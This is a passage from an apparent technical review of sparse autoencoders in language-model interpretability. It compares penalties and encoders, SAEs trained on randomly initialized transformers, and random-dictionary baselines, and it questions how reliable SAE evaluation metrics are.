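$$z_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

The first is an extreme form of shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.08 to the base model's, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. Shrinking each toward zero by $\lambda/2$, or 0.1, leaves 0.9 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, so the concept appears to be absent from the base model when it is only weak there.

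The second comes from splitting a shared concept into two latents, one for each model. The L1 penalty does not favor a single shared latent over this split, because the lengths of the two latents add up to the same total penalty. A limit on the number of active latents does favor the shared latent, because the split uses two places instead of one.

To detect false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues measured how well each latent could explain the base model's activations when freely rescaled. They did this separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction error, where a shrunken concept should appear, and for the part of the activations it had reconstructed with other latents, where a split concept should appear.

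Researchers trained two crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, one with an L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed the test. With BatchTopK, most chat-only latents passed, and they included interpretable ones for refusing harmful requests and for questions about the model's own feelings.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the labels matter for behaviour. They added groups of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how close the resulting predictions came to the chat model's own. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50 percent of the gap over the first nine tokens (words or pieces of words) of a response, compared with 6 percent for the other half. For the L1 crosscoder, the most chat-specific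 half did no better than the rest. When they ranked the L1 latents by the rescaling test instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's.

Both crosscoders captured about the same amount of the difference between the models, since using all the latents of either one closed 78 percent of the gap. The L1 penalty mainly made it hard to tell which latents were responsible. The main experiments covered only the middle layer of a small model, and even a BatchTopK crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that fine-tuning has made active in new situations.

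### Concepts with the wrong shape

The encoder also restricts what an SAE can find, whatever the penalty. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs assume that concepts are separable by a flat boundary, and TopK SAEs assume that they differ in angle. Hindupur and colleagues tested what happens when concepts break these assumptions.

The first test used clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. No straight line could separate the clusters near the centre from the others. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents with a perfect F1 score for a cluster on the outside but never scored above 0.5 for one near the centre. TopK SAEs did only moderately well on both kinds of cluster.

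A second test used five clusters, each of which varied along between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained at least 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU did better because they can use more latents for more complicated inputs.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE for data of this kind, called SpaDE. Each latent has a prototype $w_i$, a point in the space of activations, and the encoder compares the input with all the prototypes:

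$$z = \text{sparsemax}\big(-s\,\lVert x - w_i\rVert^2\big)$$

Here $s$ is a scale factor, and sparsemax turns the scores into non-negative weights that add up to 1, with zeros for prototypes that are too far away. The number of active latents can vary between inputs. SpaDE uses the same distance-weighted penalty that Huml and colleagues used to get more realistic V1 filters.

SpaDE had latents with perfect scores for both the inner and the outer cluster. It also did best on a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, where the concepts were parts of speech, and on DINOv2, an image model, where the concepts were ten object classes.

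These results show clearly that different encoders find different things, but they are weaker evidence that SpaDE finds a network's real features. The toy data was designed to break the other encoders' assumptions, and in all four tests each input belonged to only one concept. That suits a distance-based method, but superposition is supposed to involve many features active together. The experimenters also supplied the labels for parts of speech and objects, and the networks may use other variables. Hindupur and colleagues don't present SpaDE as the best SAE for every purpose. In a shorter account, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), they argue that plots of reconstruction against sparsity can't show which SAE is better at finding concepts, which agrees with the results for the wrong L0.

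### Which errors survive a change of penalty

| Error | Cause | Effect of replacing L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | L1 charges for the size of each weight | Disappears with TopK or a gate |
| False chat-only latents | L1 charges for the length of each direction | Mostly disappear with BatchTopK |
| Absorption | One active latent is cheaper than two | Remains |
| Hedging | Too few latents for correlated features | Remains, and may get worse |
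| Mixing at low L0 | Too few latents active at once | Remains unless L0 is high enough |
| Missed concepts | Concepts that don't fit the encoder's assumptions | Depends on the encoder |

Absorption is the error most closely tied to sparsity. When one feature implies another, any objective that rewards using fewer latents will favour the merged latent, unless something else in the training discourages merging. Hedging and mixing at low L0 come from minimising the reconstruction error, but only because the SAE has too few latents, or is allowed to use too few of them, to represent every feature separately.

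Bias is not a fault in itself, because an SAE needs some bias to choose among dictionaries, just as ICA needs one to choose among the rotations of whitened data. Hindupur and colleagues cite a similar result by Locatello and colleagues, that a method can separate the underlying causes of data only if its assumptions match the data's structure. In the toy experiments, sparsity was a very good assumption when the features occurred independently, and the SAE also recovered correlated features when it had enough latents and the right L0.

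The argument depends on whether a language model's features fit the assumption. Some evidently don't, because language is full of hierarchies in which one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". A sparse objective could still correctly recover the many features that don't imply one another, but a researcher can't easily tell which of a trained SAE's latents those are. Reconstruction error is a poor guide because the wrong dictionary can have a lower error than the right one.

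Agreement between penalties is weaker evidence than agreement between learning rules was in vision. There, many rules gave the same filters, including some with no rationale as theories of sparse coding, so the agreement was evidence of structure in the photographs. L1 and TopK both favor fewer active latents, so both can produce a latent for "short" that has absorbed "starts with S". Researchers found that error because they had a list of first letters, and found the false chat-only latents because they could go back to the base model's activations. They have neither kind of check for most latents.

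## What text and architecture contribute: sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

To find out how much of an SAE's output comes from what the language model has learned, researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers, run the same text through it and train an SAE on the activations. Comparing penalties can't show this, because the model stays the same throughout. The random network is a null model that keeps the text and architecture but removes everything learned, so a result that an SAE also gets from it is not evidence of learning.

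A random network still carries a lot of information about its input. A transformer splits text into tokens and looks up a vector, or embedding, for each one. Each layer then reads a running sum, the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. Even random embeddings give every occurrence of a token the same vector, and that vector stays in the sum as later layers add to it. Random vectors are also nearly perpendicular to one another. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two of them is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, every activation entering its first layer is one of 50,000 almost perpendicular vectors. This is about as sparse as data can be, so an SAE should easily learn latents for single tokens.

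### A one-layer transformer with shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model, which keeps the same weights but destroys their arrangement. Many of the resulting latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code, and Bricken and colleagues couldn't make much sense of these. One possible reason is that a random attention layer blends information from earlier tokens arbitrarily. The blend might distinguish code from prose but carry little else that a reader could name.

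Bricken and colleagues concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does. Their auto-interpretability scores seemed to be evidence against this, because the median was higher for the random model's latents than for the trained model's.

The single-token latents explain this. Bricken and colleagues classed a latent as single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 of its strongest examples. The random model had more of these latents than the trained model, and they fired only on their token even when they fired weakly. A language model can easily describe such a latent and predict where it fires. Among the other latents, those from the trained model scored higher than those from the random model, which scored about as badly as individual neurons.

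An average score can hide this difference. In an invented example, 70 percent of a random model's latents are single-token and score 0.95, while the rest score 0.60. Their average is about 0.85. A trained model gets the same average if 20 percent of its latents are single-token and score 0.95, and the rest score 0.82.

Bricken and colleagues did distinguish the two models with another test, in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, judged from a latent's description which tokens the latent should make more likely to come next. The median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained model's latents and 0.50, or chance, for the random model's. A model with random output weights could hardly do better than chance, but the result shows that testing how latents affect the output can distinguish a trained model from a random one even when testing when they fire does not.

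### Four versions of each Pythia model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to deeper networks. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained SAEs on four versions of the model and on a control.

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
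| Randomized except for embeddings | Learned | Random, matched to the trained weights |
| Fully randomized | Random, matched to the trained weights | Random, matched to the trained weights |
| Step 0 | Values before training began | Values before training began |
| Control | New noise at every occurrence of a token | Learned |

"Matched" means that the random numbers in each matrix have the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replace. The version that keeps its learned embeddings tests only what the later layers add. It is not a null model for learning in general, because embeddings contain much of what a model learns about words.

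The control keeps the learned layers but gives a word such as "cat" a different random vector each time it appears, so nothing in the activations identifies the word. If SAEs produced explainable latents from any input, they would produce them here too.

The TopK SAEs had an L0 of 32 and were trained on activations from 100 million tokens of web text. They had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. For the largest model, this meant 262,144 latents, or about five for every token in Pythia's vocabulary, which left ample room for latents that each respond to a single token.

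To score the latents, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B describe each one. The same model was then given passages with some tokens marked, and had to use the description to tell which passages were marked correctly, meaning that the latent had fired on the marked tokens. The score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen correctly marked passage above a randomly chosen incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect performance gives 1.

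The scores for trained and random models largely overlapped across model sizes, while the control scored near chance. Trained and random models were also much closer to each other than to the control on the usual measures of reconstruction. One common measure, the effect of the SAE's reconstruction on the language model's predictions, can't be part of this comparison because a random model predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

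Heap and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with ten times as much training text, with dictionaries from 16 to 128 times the width of the residual stream, and with an L0 of 16. None of these changes separated the trained and random models. For one test on the 1-billion-parameter model, they trained very poor SAEs, with only twice as many latents as dimensions and an L0 of 4. Reconstruction was clearly worse, but the auto-interpretability scores stayed similar. The scores did fall sharply in later layers when the SAEs had trained on only a million tokens. But a high average score is about as likely without learned features as with them, so by the ratio introduced earlier, it should hardly change anyone's confidence that an SAE has found learned features.

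### Latents that stay with one token

Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents differed in ways the score missed. They therefore measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over the vocabulary. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activity equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

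This measure did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low at every depth in the random models.

One sample latent from the step-0 version of the largest model fired on the token "trainers" regardless of its meaning, whether it appeared in a passage about tennis clubs, another about medical simulators or an advertisement for running shoes. At layer 28 of the version with learned embeddings, a latent fired on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". A latent from layer 8 of the trained model, by contrast, fired on words in the names of economic development agencies. The trained model also had latents that responded to specific tokens, including one at its input layer that fired on "Security".

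A group of latents with both high entropy and high scores distinguished the trained model. These latents fired on many different tokens, and a written description still predicted where. In the random models, latents that fired on more tokens generally had lower scores. High entropy alone doesn't indicate a good latent, because the control had the highest entropy of all.

The entropy measure probably understates how much the trained models had learned. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical writing. Entropy would class these as single-token latents, although each depends on the surrounding text. Even a latent that fires on every instance of a token can be a crude version of something learned. In small dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found latents that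 responded to the letter P at the start of any word, and in larger dictionaries these split into many latents that responded to P in particular contexts.

### Preserving sparse structure or creating it

Heap and colleagues proposed two reasons why SAEs work so well on random networks. The text may already have sparse structure that random layers preserve, or the random layers may create sparse structure.

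Preservation is easy to show for a single matrix. If the input is a sparse combination of dictionary elements, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The same few elements are active with the same weights, and only their directions have changed. The elements can become harder to recover, because $W$ may bring some directions closer together, but the sparse description still exists.

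A nonlinear layer offers no such guarantee, so Heap and colleagues tested one on artificial data. They generated sparse data using the Conjecture researchers' method and passed it through a random network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They also passed through Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. Then they trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs and compared how sparse the codes were at a given reconstruction quality.

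Before passing through the random network, the sparse data could be encoded much more sparsely than the noise, as expected. Afterward, the difference was small, and Heap and colleagues inferred that random layers produce fairly sparse outputs whatever the input. Results with real word vectors supported this inference. The vectors could be encoded more sparsely than matching noise, though by a smaller margin than the artificial data, and passing them through a random network made them easier to encode sparsely.

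Both explanations therefore have some support, and Heap and colleagues left open which one matters more in a full transformer. Sparsity created by the layers could account for good reconstruction, but it can't by itself account for the auto-interpretability scores. A description of the text can predict where a latent fires only if the latent's activity depends on the text, so these scores require random layers to preserve information about the tokens.

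*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a separate experiment in which linear models predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The linear models explained about 45 percent of the variance in location from the learned embeddings alone, and still explained about 38 percent after the embeddings had passed through all the layers with random weights. The trained layers did better than the random ones, but much of the location information the linear models used was already in the embeddings.

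A sparse autoencoder can find structure in an untrained transformer because tokens repeat in text. Similarly, in vision, the statistics of photographs determined the shape of the filters under many different learning rules.

### The single-token objection

The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis seemed to show activity related to the photographs because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for running many tests at once. When the first version of Heap and colleagues' paper appeared, people compared SAEs to the salmon, and someone on a forum asked how much the findings should change an outsider's view of SAEs.

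One participant replied that the scores were similar because random models still have single-token latents, which are the easiest to explain. Latents that respond to a token's position in the text had been found in a trained model, but the participant didn't expect an SAE to find them in a random one. A commenter quoted in the thread blamed the methods for evaluating SAEs and predicted that latents from random networks would be much worse on close inspection.

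The evidence largely supports these replies, including the evidence that Heap and colleagues gathered. But the replies apply to the latents rather than the score, so a high average score still doesn't prove that an SAE has found learned features. A single-token latent isn't a safe example of a learned feature either.

The salmon comparison is also misleading in one respect, because the salmon's brain did not respond to the photographs, whereas a random transformer's activations do depend on the text. The latents describe that dependence correctly, but it is a mistake to attribute it to learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this distinction in an experiment on BERT, an older language model. Simple classifiers identified parts of speech from every layer much better than a baseline that always gave the most common answer, but only the middle layers were significantly better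 when compared with 100 random versions of BERT. The other layers also carry grammatical information, but much of it comes from the tokens, so the trained model's improvement over the random versions is the better measure of what it has learned.

Heap and colleagues narrowed their claim when they revised their paper. The first version, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. They retitled it *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* for ICLR 2026. They now say explicitly that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones, and that the mistake is treating aggregate scores as proof. Their experiments support this claim much better than the original one.

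Other measures of SAE quality have problems too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the metrics in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. Two failed several checks at their usual settings, and Chanin recommends that researchers stop using them. The others varied more between repeated runs on the same SAE than researchers had assumed.

### Comparing the dictionaries directly

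If scores can't separate trained from random models, one could compare the dictionaries themselves. In a forum discussion, a researcher described doing this by matching each latent with the most similar direction in the other dictionary and averaging the similarities. The researcher, who was working from memory without the data at hand, put the average above 0.95 for two SAEs with different random starts on the same trained model, and below 0.3 when one SAE came from a trained model and the other from a randomized one. The 0.95 figure can't hold for SAEs in general, since Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement between random starts in larger TopK SAEs.

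Even if the figures are right, they don't show that the latents stand for different things. If all of a model's activations are rotated by a matrix $R$, an SAE can reconstruct them equally well by rotating its encoder and decoder to match, and every latent will still fire on exactly the same text. But each latent's direction changes from $d_i$ to $Rd_i$, and in a high-dimensional space a random rotation makes the two almost perpendicular. In 512 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions to any given one has a similarity of a little under 0.2. A figure below 0.3 may therefore mean only that the two models use different coordinates, which is nearly certain once the weights are randomized.

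Comparing when latents fire avoids this problem. Bricken and colleagues did this for two transformers trained separately on the same text. A latent for Arabic script in one had a counterpart in the other, and their activity correlated at 0.91. The same comparison between a trained and a random model would show which of the trained model's latents the text and architecture can produce without learning.

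*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes a different approach, keeping the trained model and randomizing parts of the SAE instead.

### Board games, where training made a clear difference

Trained and random models are easier to tell apart when researchers know what a trained model should represent. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small transformers that had learned to continue lists of moves, one in chess and one in Othello. The lists never show the board, but a model needs to track it to predict legal moves.

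They trained SAEs on the sixth of eight layers and checked them against the true position of every piece. For the first measure, coverage, they found the latent that best detects each possible fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and averaged these latents' F1 scores. For the second, reconstruction, they selected latents that are right about some fact at least 95 percent of the time, then used them to fill in the board in new games.

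| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random models did very badly, in contrast to the Pythia results. This is probably because no single token contains the answer. Whether a knight is on f3 depends on all the moves so far, and a latent tied to one token can't represent them all.

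The random models' coverage scores are also partly due to chance. Chess has 768 possible facts of this kind, of which at most 32 are true at once, so a latent that was always on would have an average F1 of no more than 0.08. The random chess model scored only slightly higher, at 0.11. Othello has only 128 possible facts, of which up to 64 can be true at once, so accidental matches are more likely. Each Othello token also identifies the square where a player has just placed a disc, so even single-token latents give some information about the board.

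This is good evidence that SAEs can recover something a network has learned. It doesn't show that they recover most of it, because the linear probes, trained with the correct answers, scored much higher on coverage. Karvonen and colleagues also chose which facts to look for, and nobody has a comparable list for a model of ordinary language.

The random model isn't a sufficient control even here. In the chess example near the beginning, nearly all of an early layer's score came from pieces still on their starting squares. That score would have looked like a discovery next to a random model's 0.01, and some of the 0.85 in the table may also come from pieces on their starting squares.

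## Random dictionaries as a test of what training adds

Experimenters can keep a trained network and use a random dictionary as the null model, instead of randomizing the network. Computer vision researchers ran a version of this test long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model.

### Learned and random dictionaries in image recognition

To find out whether the learning step or the encoding step, which finds the weights for each new image, made sparse coding so useful for recognizing objects, Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, combined dictionaries from several sources with several encoders. They then trained a simple classifier on the resulting codes. One dictionary consisted of samples picked at random from the training data, and another of random numbers. With sparse coding as the encoder, the accuracies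 were:

| Dictionary | CIFAR-10 | NORB | Caltech 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by sparse coding | 78.5% | 94.1% | 72.6% |
| Random samples of the data | 76.6% | 95.0% | 72.6% |
| Random numbers | 74.0% | 93.8% | 67.2% |

The encoder mattered more than the dictionary. On CIFAR-10, replacing the learned dictionary with random image patches lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, while keeping the learned dictionary but switching to an encoder that activates one element per patch lowered it by 7.7. Random patches with a simple threshold as the encoder reached 79.1 percent on the test set, compared with 78.8 percent when sparse coding was used both to learn the dictionary and to encode the images. These figures are now out of date, though some were the best of their time.

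Coates and Ng attribute this to the size of the dictionary. They used 1,600 elements for patches with 108 dimensions, so some element lies fairly near any patch, and the classifier can use that element's response to work out roughly where the patch lies in that space. They expected learning to matter more in small dictionaries.

Random patches still carry information about photographs, unlike random numbers, which did clearly worse on two of the three datasets. Accuracy also measures only how useful the codes are to a classifier, and a dictionary can be useful even if none of its elements is a true cause of the images.

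### Planting 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used random dictionaries to test SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They began with artificial data, where they could check the learned directions against the true ones. Each activation was a sum of, on average, 20 features from a set of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, and the features occurred independently, so errors could not come from a narrow dictionary, a wrong L0 or a hierarchy of features.

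When all features were equally frequent, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, though they explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

An explained variance of 67 percent sounds like partial success, but a random dictionary of this size would get nearly as much. Take any activation of length one, and let $b_j$ be its cosine similarity with the random direction $d_j$. Suppose the encoder keeps the $k$ directions with the largest similarities and adds them up with weights $b_j$. The component of this sum along the activation is

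$$S = \sum_{j\ \text{kept}} b_j^2$$

The parts that point elsewhere are nearly perpendicular to one another, so their combined squared length is also about $S$. With the best overall scaling, the share of variance explained is therefore

$$\frac{S^2}{S^2+S} = \frac{S}{1+S}$$

The 20 largest of 3,200 similarities in 100 dimensions have an average $b_j^2$ of about 0.08, so $S$ is about 1.6 and the explained share is about 60 percent, whatever the data are. The three failing SAEs explained barely more than this.

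In a second version, the features' frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four SAEs now explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

The test is hard because, by the rough formula for when recovery is possible in principle, 20 active features out of 3,200 need about 100 dimensions, which left none to spare. But TopK's success shows that the data determined the directions in the first version. BatchTopK differs from TopK only in applying its limit to a batch of inputs rather than to each input, so the failure probably comes from how these SAEs train, not from sparse coding itself. Korznikov and colleagues likewise attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit, which leaves training less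 room to find other solutions.

An architecture's performance also seems to depend on the details of training. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench, the benchmark with 16,384 known features, TopK again recovered features best and Matryoshka came last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who built the benchmark, had found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best, but they used different settings and a different measure.

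In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) also found good reconstruction with wrong directions, after training 200 SAEs on artificial data with nested features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the typical true feature's best match had a similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7, and no SAE recovered the whole dictionary. The SAEs also activated about ten times too many latents, so they are weaker evidence about truly sparse codes.

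### Freezing parts of an SAE

Language models offer no such list of true directions to check against, so for the second half of their study Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The dictionary directions are random and never change. The encoder trains as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start at random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
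- **Frozen encoder.** The directions that determine when each latent fires are random and fixed. Only the firing thresholds and the decoder train.

All versions were trained on 500 million tokens of web text, using activations from two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. The evaluation used explained variance, an auto-interpretability score and two other common tests.

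Sparse probing picks the latent whose activity differs most between texts with and without some property, such as a language or a news topic, and measures how well that latent alone predicts the property. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test, from the RAVEL benchmark, measures whether experimenters can change one fact without changing related facts. For example, they replace some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how often the target fact changes as intended and how often the other facts stay the same.

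For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160, the averages over three training runs were:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

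The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which does much worse on editing. The editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse on probing. The fully frozen versions also reconstruct far less of the input. With JumpReLU, the frozen decoder explains 0.58 of the variance and the frozen encoder about 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the trained SAE.

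The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained one. Some of the best latents from the constrained SAEs had sensible descriptions, such as expressions about future events and deadlines. The frozen encoder did much worse overall, with only about 30 percent of its latents scoring above 0.7.

This last result matters because interpretability and probing depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. A frozen decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, although each latent must learn something that suits its random direction. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter null model for these two tests, and trained SAEs outperform it on both.

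### Ties, noise and scores near the floor

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the trained SAEs beat each frozen version, across the three layers and two SAE designs. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on editing, so it is too strong to say that the frozen versions "match" them. With only three runs per version, the tests may also have missed small but real gaps.

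The probing test is also noisy. In the SAEBench audit, Chanin ran the one-latent test five times on the same published Gemma SAE and estimated that two single scores must differ by at least 0.035 to be reliably different. The gap between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE was smaller than that, at 0.03. A newer version of the test uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and can detect differences of about 0.004, so it would give a much more precise comparison.

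The probing test also has a ceiling. On artificial data, Chanin found that almost every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99 percent accuracy when the probe could use 16 latents, although the average similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test therefore can't show that a dictionary is right or that two dictionaries are equally good.

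Editing scores need a different correction, because an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5. It fails completely on the target but preserves everything else. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama confirms this, since it scored 0.485 on editing despite explaining none of the variance and having a probing accuracy of 0.50. The trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on Llama and on layer 19 of Gemma, so the near-ties there mainly show that none of the SAEs could edit much.

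Layer 12 of Gemma is the only informative case. The trained SAE scored 0.22 above the 0.5 baseline, the frozen encoder 0.14 above it, and the frozen decoder about 0.05 above it, so random decoder directions lost roughly three quarters of the effect. Only the soft-frozen decoder kept the whole effect, so the argument about editing depends on how random that decoder is.

### How much a latent can learn within 37 degrees

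Korznikov and colleagues argue that a cosine similarity limit of 0.8, or 37 degrees, leaves almost no room to learn. They calculate that in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space, the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within 37 degrees of any of the 73,728 starting directions is less than one in $10^{315}$. A soft-frozen latent therefore can't point directly at the feature it is supposed to represent.

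The calculation is correct, but it leaves out what a latent can do without pointing straight at a feature. Let $r$ be the latent's random starting direction and $f$ a feature perpendicular to it. The latent can move to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

This has length one, because $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$, and satisfies the cap exactly. Its similarity with the feature is 0.6, whereas the best of 73,728 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.09. The cap therefore allows training to align a latent with one feature much more closely than chance would, even though most of the latent's direction remains random.

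Several latents can also represent a feature together. If four latents each contain $0.6f$ and their random parts are unrelated, their sum has a similarity of 0.83 with $f$, and with ten latents the similarity is 0.92. So a soft-frozen SAE could represent learned features accurately even if no single latent did.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter caps. Putting those results beside the fully frozen decoder, with directions drawn evenly from all possible ones, shows what each bit of movement adds:

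| Minimum similarity with the start | Largest angle | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0° | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| None (fully trained) | Any | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The first 18 degrees close about 60 percent of the gap in explained variance and 75 percent of the gap in editing. Editing gets much better than with the fully frozen decoder as soon as the directions can learn a little, which suggests that the editing test is sensitive to learning. Korznikov and colleagues take the stable editing scores under tighter caps as a sign that it is not. Probing scores hardly change under any of the caps, and the differences among the first four rows are within the noise.

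The idea for the soft-frozen version came from watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5 percent of training it already explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work largely by making small adjustments to random directions. This could help explain why SAEs with different random starts end up with such different latents. It would also be a problem for labeling latents one at a time, even if groups of them do carry learned features.

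Korznikov and colleagues consider the defence that latents have meaning only in groups. They reply that researchers label, adjust and interpret single latents, so the main uses of SAEs would be undermined if this were true. They also point out that the best frozen version trailed by only 3 to 8 percent when the probe could use five latents. For the soft-frozen decoder on layer 12, however, the gap grew from 0.06 with one latent to 0.13 with five, so small groups of its latents captured these concepts much less well than small groups of trained ones.

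### Useful directions by chance

A fully frozen decoder has learned nothing about where features point, yet its scores are well above zero. For reconstruction, the formula from the artificial data accounts for nearly all of this. It needs only the number of dimensions, the dictionary size and L0:

| Activations | Predicted for a random dictionary | Measured with BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
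| Gemma 2 2B, layer 19 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The prediction would be the same for pure noise, so an explained variance of about 0.4 in an SAE of this size is not evidence of structure in the activations. An explained variance of 0.85 is well above what chance can produce, so the trained SAE has learned something about the activations, but the artificial data show that it may not have learned the right directions.

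The frozen decoder in the main comparison scored higher, at 0.57, because more of its directions pointed where real activations vary most. Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a Gaussian distribution with the same pairwise correlations as those activations. Like the random image patches of 2011, this dictionary contains information about the data without any training.

Probing benefits from chance in another way, because the experimenter uses labelled examples to pick the best latent out of tens of thousands. Among $m$ random directions in $n$ dimensions, the largest similarity with a chosen direction is a little under

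$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}$$

For Gemma's 73,728 latents this gives the 0.09 mentioned above, which is a poor match but can be enough to detect a broad concept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that French and English texts lie 20 standard deviations apart along the ideal direction and that the noise is equal in all directions. Along the best random direction they are 1.8 standard deviations apart, and a single threshold classifies about 81 percent of texts correctly. For a typical random direction, the figure would be about 58 percent.

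The similarity of the best chance match depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the size of the dictionary, which enters only through its logarithm. If the activations varied along just 50 dimensions, the best of the same 73,728 directions would have a similarity of about 0.56. Chance matches are therefore much easier to get when activations vary mostly along a few directions. A narrow concept that barely changes the activations is a better test because it is harder to match by chance.

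*TRAIL-UKB* (2026) compares random directions with an SAE trained on a model of patients' medical histories, keeping only the largest activations of each. The random directions exceeded the SAE on some measures of how strongly a latent concentrates in particular medical contexts, but they left 67 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.2 percent for the SAE. A latent that fires mostly for one kind of patient may therefore be selective by chance, and a researcher can't rule this out by looking only at selectivity.

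### From a verdict on SAEs to a verdict on their tests

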